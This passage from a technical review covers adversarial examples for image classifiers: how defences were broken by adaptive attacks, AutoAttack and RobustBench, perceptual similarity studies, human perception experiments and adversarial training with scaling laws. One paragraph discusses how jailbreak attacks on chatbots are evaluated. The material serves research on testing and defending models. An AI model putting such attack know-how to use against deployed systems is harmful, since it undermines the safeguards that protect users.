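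Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image that the model still classified correctly. Several defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, because the training used an attack too weak to find real adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. But all had passed peer review, and most had been tested against an attack that their designers considered adaptive.

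Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an adaptive attack, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test can still catch many mistakes. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified one weakness of PGD as its fixed step size, which somebody has to choose. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far.

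The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability. If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1, the other probabilities are almost 0, and the whole expression vanishes. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but a computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio,

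$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

in which $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified image with scores of 10, 6 and 2, it is $-4/8=-0.5$. With scores of 1,000, 600 and 200 it is still $-0.5$, so confidence alone no longer hides the gradient.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD that use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible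 attack.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models. It limits perturbations to 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack tests these reliably. This rule excludes randomized smoothing, so a defence's absence from the ranking is not evidence that it fails.

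RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. It also flags a result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero prompted this rule. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the gradient nearly useless. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%.

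*VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the ranking includes no ordinary models as a baseline, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy the robust models lose.

### Testing the attacks themselves

Cinà and colleagues turned the question round and used a fixed set of models to rank attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image they took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found, and treated these results as a single best attack. If $A^*$ is the area under its accuracy curve, $A$ the area for the attack under test, $\rho$ the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, the score is

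$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}.$$

Suppose a weaker attack on the six images finds perturbations of 1, 3, 3, 8 and 9. At a budget of 4, its success rate is 60%, the same as the best attack's. But the area under its curve is 4, compared with 3.5 for the best attack, so its score is $(7.5-4)/(7.5-3.5)$, or 87.5%.

The most surprising finding was that scores depended heavily on the software. For L1 perturbations, which limit the sum of all the changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in a widely used library scored about 26%. By default, the library restarted the search five times and used up the allowance before it could try smaller budgets. With no limit on perturbation size, the two versions had success rates of 100% and 98.8%, so the usual measure would have shown almost none of the difference. The original code did worse on ImageNet,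 where it scored 36% for L2 perturbations, against 96% for a version in another library that used the newer loss.

These scores penalise attacks that would do better with more computation, and they compare each attack only with the best results found so far. No attack scored 100% in the overall ranking, which is a good reason to combine several attacks when testing a defence.

### When there is no right class or budget

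All these measures assume that an image has a correct class and that the attacker can change the image only within a set limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these assumptions no longer hold in research on language models. An attacker who tries to get a harmful answer from a chatbot may write any text, and people can disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often ask another language model to judge. Many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also get a near-perfect score without being safe.

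The worst case is also harder to find. Text changes in whole words or word fragments, so gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did. For images, automated methods did better than experts, which made a standard test like AutoAttack possible. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may not be able to repeat an experiment on the same system.

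Most of these attacks are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because they have no original input whose correct class the attacker must preserve. The argument therefore applies to the wider field, and robust accuracy on images remains as well defined as before. But Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, also say that many evaluations of image defences still lack rigour, and that even the "toy" problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

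## How large and how visible the changes are

A budget is supposed to keep a perturbation small enough that people still see the right class. Many papers go further and assume that people will not notice the change at all. A person can notice the change to a photograph and still recognise the panda in it, so the two requirements need separate tests. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations with pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

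### Five measures on one small image

The table compares four ways of changing a greyscale image of 4 by 4 pixels that shows a light vertical line on a dark background. The four pixels in the second column have a value of 0.8, and the other twelve have a value of 0.2.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every pixel by 0.1 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
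| Raise and lower alternate pixels by 0.1, as on a chessboard | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Make one dark pixel light | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Move the line one column to the right | 8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

The first two changes are the same size in every norm, although one only brightens the picture and the other covers it with speckles. Moving the line gives by far the largest L2 distance, but a person would still see the same line. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about photographs, where a slight shift or rotation is hard to see but produces a large norm. Removing a few important edges can produce a small norm but be easy to see.

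Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an image's average pixel value, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two images. Identical images score 1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 changes the average from 0.35 to 0.45, so the first factor is 0.97 and the other two stay at 1. Moving the line makes the covariance negative, because the light pixels of each image now coincide with dark pixels of the other. (Real software computes SSIM in small windows, averages the results and adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero. The table treats the image as one window and omits the constants.)

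The perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) corrects for such movements. It first aligns the altered image with the original, using a transformation $\psi$ that can shift, rotate or tilt the picture, and then applies SSIM:

$$\mathrm{PASS}(x',x)=\mathrm{SSIM}\big(\psi(x',x),\,x\big).$$

Zhang and Li therefore tell attackers to keep only adversarial examples whose PASS is above some threshold. But in one table they treat a high PASS as a sign of visibility, and give FGSM four asterisks and DeepFool one. FGSM's perturbations were about 30 times as large as DeepFool's in their own tests. The asterisks make sense as ratings of visibility but not as values of PASS, and an attacker who used them to find methods with a high PASS would choose the most conspicuous ones.

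Learned measures replace the fixed formula with a neural network. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which feeds both images into a trained network and adds up the squared differences between their internal activations, layer by layer. Its designers fitted the weight of each difference to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A lower LPIPS means greater similarity. Adversarial examples are a reason for caution about such measures, because they show that two images can look the same to people and still produce very different activations. Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples disappointing for this reason.

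### When a small norm changes what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. To show that it isn't necessary, they cite two CIFAR-10 images that fool a network after being slightly shifted and rotated. Each differs from its original in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values, with an L2 distance of at least 15.8.

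They tested the second claim on 399 people recruited online, who each sorted 25 images into ten classes. One group saw original images, another saw adversarial examples made to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images with perturbations of similar norm, made to fool both. To make the third group's images for the L0 test, a researcher manually edited handwritten digits, changing about 35 of their 784 pixels on average. For the other two norms, an algorithm searched for perturbations that gave the image a low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original.

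| Perturbation | People's accuracy on original images | On images made to fool only the network | On images made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small norm therefore does not guarantee that people still see the right class. But the result depends on the limits used. The experiment's L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 tests now use, and its L2 limit of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. Their experiment is strong evidence against using norms as a general measure of similarity, but it does not show that today's standard tests change the true class of many images. It also measured only whether people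 gave the right label, not whether they noticed a change.

SSIM is not a reliable replacement for norms. Sharif and colleagues show two photographs of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, while the first photograph and a noisy copy of it score only 0.77. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* also tested people on small changes and advises against SSIM and network representations as well as norms. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), which collected people's ratings of adversarial examples, agrees that norms are unsuitable but considers automatic measures of image quality a solid alternative.

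### Adversarial examples with no norm limit

If norms are a poor guide, an attacker might as well ignore them and make changes that people tend to overlook, such as recolouring a wall. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines such an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: people give the altered image the same label as the original, the model gives it a different one, and people's average rating of how real it looks differs from that of unaltered images by no more than a set tolerance.

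The third condition replaces the budget, and only people can check it. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on unrestricted attacks either did not evaluate image quality or relied on automatic scores. They built SCOOTER, a standard procedure for testing such attacks on people, and applied it to six attacks. Three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which can also generate images from scratch.

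The victim model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. The originals were 2,966 ImageNet photographs, chosen by hand to exclude any that already looked edited. The 346 participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, shown one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further images were used to check that participants were paying attention.

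Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not show that two sets of images look equally real. The test assumes that the average ratings of real and adversarial images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data reject such a difference in both directions. They based the 0.2 tolerance on how much the average rating of real photographs varied across simulated groups of participants.

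| Attack | Method | Success rate | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colouring model | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with colours typical of them | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
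| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. The size of the gap matters because a study that is too small would also fail, so failure alone does not prove that people can tell the images apart. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, also failed, with a gap of 1.01 and a success rate of only 3.6%.

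Fazlija and colleagues see no correlation between an attack's success and how well it escapes notice. In their data, however, the attacks that fooled the network more often generally got lower ratings. This suggests a correlation, but six attacks are too few to be sure.

The test is strict. Participants knew that some images were altered and had just practised finding them, so they were more alert than someone scrolling past a picture. The robust victim model also probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues argue that the choice of victim model does not explain their results, because ratings were almost unrelated to how many of four ordinary networks each image also fooled. But all the images were made to fool the robust network, so the ratings do not show how visible an attack on an ordinary network would be.

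Automatic scores predicted people's judgements poorly. A combination of eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the least convincing. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings image by image. None matched the ratings well for all six attacks. The most consistent, a learned score called TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings for SemanticAdv but less than 0.14 for four of the others. This is much worse than the 2019 rating study would suggest, perhaps because recolouring or redrawing a picture differs from the noise and compression errors that many quality measures were designed to detect.

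Zhang and Li proposed constructing adversarial examples without perturbing a given image, to avoid searching for the right perturbation size, which differs from model to model. In 2018, Yang Song and colleagues generated adversarial images from scratch, but SCOOTER excludes such images because its definition requires an original. Of the attacks tested, ACA comes closest, because its images only vaguely resemble the photographs it starts from. ACA has no pixel budget to tune, but people still noticed that something was wrong with its images, often because the main object looked abstract and the background lacked detail.

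### Whether people can be fooled

The usual definition of an adversarial example requires that people see the correct class, which rules out any example that fools people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead defined the correct class as the one people see when they have plenty of time, then tested people who had very little time.

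Gradients cannot be computed for a brain, so "Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" relied on perturbations transferring from neural networks to people. The researchers optimised each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blurring at the edges of human vision. The L-infinity budget was 32/255, four times the common setting and large enough to notice. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and had to choose between two classes such as cat and dog.

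The people might have made more mistakes simply because the perturbation degraded the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation was the same size but almost never fooled a network. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference, and an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by its spread) of 0.66. Its first experiment has the same number of participants in each group as the earlier study, so it probably uses the same data and is not a replication.

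In another test, people had to choose between two classes that were both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation biased their answers towards that class as well as making the picture harder to recognise.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time to guess how a machine had labeled an image. In the first of eight experiments, people were shown the machine's label and a random one, and chose the machine's 74% of the time. In a version with 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

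Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a participant needed to match the machine on only two of 48 images to count as above chance. Average agreement in that experiment was 10%, where guessing would give 2%. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the images and four labels for each. When the alternatives were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious visual feature with the image, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

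Most of the images in this dispute were abstract patterns or had conspicuous marks, so they provide little evidence about faint perturbations of photographs. The closest case to such perturbations was a set of altered handwritten digits, where average agreement was 16% and chance was 11%. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda image.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations, with budgets from 2 to 16 levels out of 255. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and, with no time limit, chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not base their choice on it.

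| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Average preference above 50% (95% interval) | Cohen's d at a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3–5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5–7 points | 0.20 |
| 4 | One object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points | 0.18 |

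Each experiment also used other classes. The result of the second experiment could be due only to sharpening or blurring, which might make a cat look more or less like a cat. The fourth experiment rules this out, because people's choices from the same pair changed when the question changed from "cat" to "truck". The bias also grew with the perturbation budget.

The effect is small. At a budget of 2, people in the fourth experiment chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3%. People would score 52% if they detected the signal on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest; the equivalent detection rate for the network is about 71%. People also made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even at a budget of 16. So the experiments show that the perturbations influence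 judgement when people are forced to choose, but not that an attacker can make an unhurried person mistake a truck for a cat. All seven researchers behind the 2018 study also worked on this one, so a replication by another group would be particularly useful.

### Patterns that people can barely see

In their account of non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues described perturbations as carrying evidence that people cannot see. The human experiments suggest that people do register some of it, but give it far less weight than networks do. This fits the claim that the patterns belong to the data, since people also learn from natural images. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to subtle statistics of natural images, rather than to any likeness between a network's design and the brain's, because two very different kinds of network produced perturbations that influenced people.

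At least part of the effect may arise simply because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen or weaken ordinary visible features, as in Goh's account of robust features leaking into relabelled images. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often disrupted or enhanced the edges of objects. In a later experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people preferred perturbations from networks built on self-attention (which relates distant parts of an image to each other) to those from convolutional networks (d = 0.91). The self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose the image with more edge content, although that correlation was only 0.16. People may therefore be responding to faint changes in the shapes they always use, but the experiments do not separate this explanation from sensitivity to fragile textures.

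The results also cover only some adversarial examples. Perturbations made to fool several networks at once favour patterns that the networks share. When Elsayed and colleagues used fewer networks to perturb one cat photograph, the result looked less like a dog. Nakkiran's single-network perturbations would probably have no effect on people, but none of these studies tested that.

The studies also don't measure people's robust accuracy, because researchers can only test people with attacks designed against something else. Elsayed and colleagues note that people with unlimited time might be fundamentally more robust than networks, perhaps because the brain has many feedback connections. They also note that people might be just as vulnerable as networks, but to perturbations that nobody knows how to compute.

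## Whether training on adversarial examples removes the weakness

Adversarial training, the most direct response to adversarial examples, trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. It has withstood strong attacks far better than most other defences, but the best networks still get about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images wrong under attack.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, add an attacker to the problem:

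$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most for the current weights, and training then changes the weights to lower that loss. If this loss were near zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model.

The loss has many separate peaks around each image, so PGD might stop at a low one and miss the inner maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the strongest gradient-based attack, though a higher peak that gradient-based methods cannot find may still exist.

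### One training step

For CIFAR-10, a training step went as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Start from a random point within 8/255 of each image and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, this time with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

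The third step holds the perturbation fixed, even though new weights would also change the best perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification for smooth functions, provided the attack has found the true maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

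To see what such a step changes, suppose a logistic regression has two inputs with weights of 1 and 10, and an example of class +1 has the values 1 and 0.1. The attacker may change each value by 0.2, and lowering both raises the loss most.

| Training | Input used | Score | Weights after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0.1) | 2 | (1.12, 10.01) |
| Adversarial | (0.8, −0.1) | −0.2 | (1.44, 9.95) |

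The ordinary step raises both weights. The adversarial step raises the weight of the first input, whose sign the attacker cannot reverse, and lowers the weight of the second.

### The first robust networks

Mądry and colleagues used a wide residual network that reaches 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it had the following accuracies.

| Attack, with a budget of 8/255 | Accuracy |
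|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, built on a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, built on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Training on weaker attacks did not work as well. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD because of label leaking. Training against PGD also failed on small networks, which learned to put every image in the same class even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

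In their survey, Zhang and Li write that adversarially trained models resist white-box attacks but remain vulnerable to examples built on other models. The table shows the reverse. The pattern they describe is a warning sign of masked gradients, so it probably applies to networks trained on one-step attacks and not to those trained with PGD.

### The regularization effect

The survey recommends adversarial training in two situations, when a model overfits and when security matters. The version it describes mixes clean and attacked images. For a batch of $m$ images, $k$ of them attacked, the loss is

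$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{attacked}}L(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacked images. Zhang and Li say that an equal split works best. They also say that this kind of training exposes a model's defects, and it does, since the attack keeps finding errors that ordinary test images would almost never reveal.

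They were right that adversarial training takes more computation than dropout or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Those methods add almost no computation to a training step, whereas PGD runs the network forwards and backwards for every step of the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with ten attack steps, a training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

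But adversarial training turned out to suffer from overfitting, which a regularizer should reduce. Engineers usually train large networks for as long as they can, with little harm to accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training seriously harms robust accuracy on test images. They found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the house-number dataset SVHN, with both L-infinity and L2 budgets.

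Stopping early avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues showed that the basic method with early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate algorithms published since. None of the other remedies they tried, including data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), did significantly better on its own. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a regularization effect, but they fit the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness on training images carried over poorly to test images. Both sets of results suggest that robust training needs more data.

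### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Zhang and Li expected only a small loss of accuracy, but the network in the table above lost about eight percentage points. *VanillaBench* cites a 2018 analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that found the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to be inherent, not just a result of poor training.

It is easy to construct data for which this is true. Suppose each input has one robust feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many faint features that together identify the label almost perfectly. The attacker cannot change the robust feature but can make the faint ones look exactly like those of the other class.

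The robust feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs must follow the faint features on at least four fifths of that 5%. An attacked input whose robust feature is right looks the same as a clean input of the other class whose robust feature is wrong. The classifier therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of those attacked inputs, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

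A method called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, lets the engineer choose a point on this trade-off. It separates robust error into ordinary errors and boundary errors, in which the model is right on the clean image but the attacker can change its answer. The loss has a term for each:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

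Here $f(x)$ stands for the model's output probabilities, and $D$ measures how far they move under attack. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping the answer stable relative to getting it right.

How much accuracy real networks lose depends on the comparison. *VanillaBench* compared robust models with the published accuracy of the same architecture under ordinary training, where available. On clean images, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity training, 4.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with L2 training, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

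For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap over all models was 17.5 points, but this is probably too high. The baseline for the most robust CIFAR-100 model works out at 95.34%, which is the accuracy *VanillaBench* gives for a similar network on the much easier CIFAR-10. Using only exact matches gives a gap of 14.0 points.

Training on adversarial examples can also help with ordinary tasks. RobustBench lists generalization and transfer learning, in which engineers retrain a network for a new task, among the uses of this research. Cihang Xie and colleagues raised accuracy on clean images with AdvProp, a method that trains a network on both clean and attacked images but normalises the two separately inside the network. Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that robust ImageNet networks often transfer better than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself.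 Features that survive an attack are apparently useful beyond the original task. The constructed example above has only one robust feature, and natural images presumably have many, so its severe trade-off may not apply to them.

### Synthetic images and scaling laws

If robust training is short of data, more images should help, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers began to generate more. Results improved with better image generators, and in 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 with the help of images from a diffusion model.

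Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted curves to the results. For images as good as real ones, the main curve is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third does not, so it sets a floor that no amount of scale can lower.

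The fitted curves indicated that Wang's network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's, which had 267 million. Another network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. The largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

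Bartoldson and colleagues forecast, however, that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching their estimate of people's robust accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network required. Running them would occupy 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time for roughly 3,000 years.

This forecast extrapolates the curves very far beyond the data. It also applies only to the training method and family of networks tested, and a better method could have a lower floor. Still, three curves constructed in different ways gave similar answers, and the curves predicted results on synthetic datasets that were not used to fit them.

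### Attacked images that change class

Part of the floor may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images, labelled the attacked versions of those images. The three people then labelled the clean versions and were considerably more accurate.

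An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had created a fairly clear picture of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

Sharif and colleagues had shown that perturbations can mislead people at about three times the usual L-infinity budget. Here, people were misled at the standard 8/255, probably because the attacked network was robust. To fool such a network, a perturbation has to alter patterns that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which people were also easier to mislead with attacks built on robust networks.

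If people were right on all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the forecast ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both numbers. But the human figure comes from three people who helped to run the study, and it is an upper bound because they never looked at those 7,371 images. It also does not measure human robust accuracy, because nobody designed the perturbations to fool people.

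Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This comparison favors the network, because it leaves out only images that the network got wrong, but the network still scores about 17 points below the estimate for people.

### The best current scores

According to *VanillaBench*, which used the RobustBench ranking in July 2026, these were the leading models.

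| Test | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy on ImageNet, because some of the ordinary models trained on enormous additional datasets and 29 of the 30 robust ones did not. The robust ImageNet score also uses a perturbation budget half as large as the one for CIFAR-10.

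All four leaders use MeanSparse, which Sajjad Amini and colleagues published in 2024. This method thins out a network's internal features after training. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues and almost the same clean accuracy, so most of its robustness seems to come from large-scale adversarial training. No model in the ranking was newer than 2024, so the scores may lag behind the research, but they don't suggest rapid progress.

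*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure outside the ranking, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, for a network that had no adversarial training. That network behaves randomly, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. RobustBench excludes such models because they are too hard to test reliably, and the result cannot count as a record until outsiders have tested it with an adaptive attack.

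### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training protects networks against search methods not used in training, although Zhang and Li's main complaint about defences was that protection against one attack may not carry over to another. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy under a 30-step attack with a different loss function was 46.8%, slightly higher than under 20 steps of PGD. Networks trained on PGD examples also lead the rankings based on AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

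Robustness did not carry over well to perturbations larger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test budget passed that value. Durgule's network with the smaller training budget also lost most of its robustness when the test budget doubled.

The protection also depends on the norm used in training. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change four pixel values by 0.25 each, about eight times what an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, so training with that L-infinity budget never includes such a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues did report good accuracy for their MNIST network at an L2 distance of 4.5, but they also say that perturbations of that size could confuse people. High accuracy on such images suggests that PGD had not found the worst perturbations.

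More recently, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity ranking and reported an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points. This is presumably the accuracy a model loses when the attacker may choose the norm. If so, much of the protection depends on the attacker using the norm the model was trained against.

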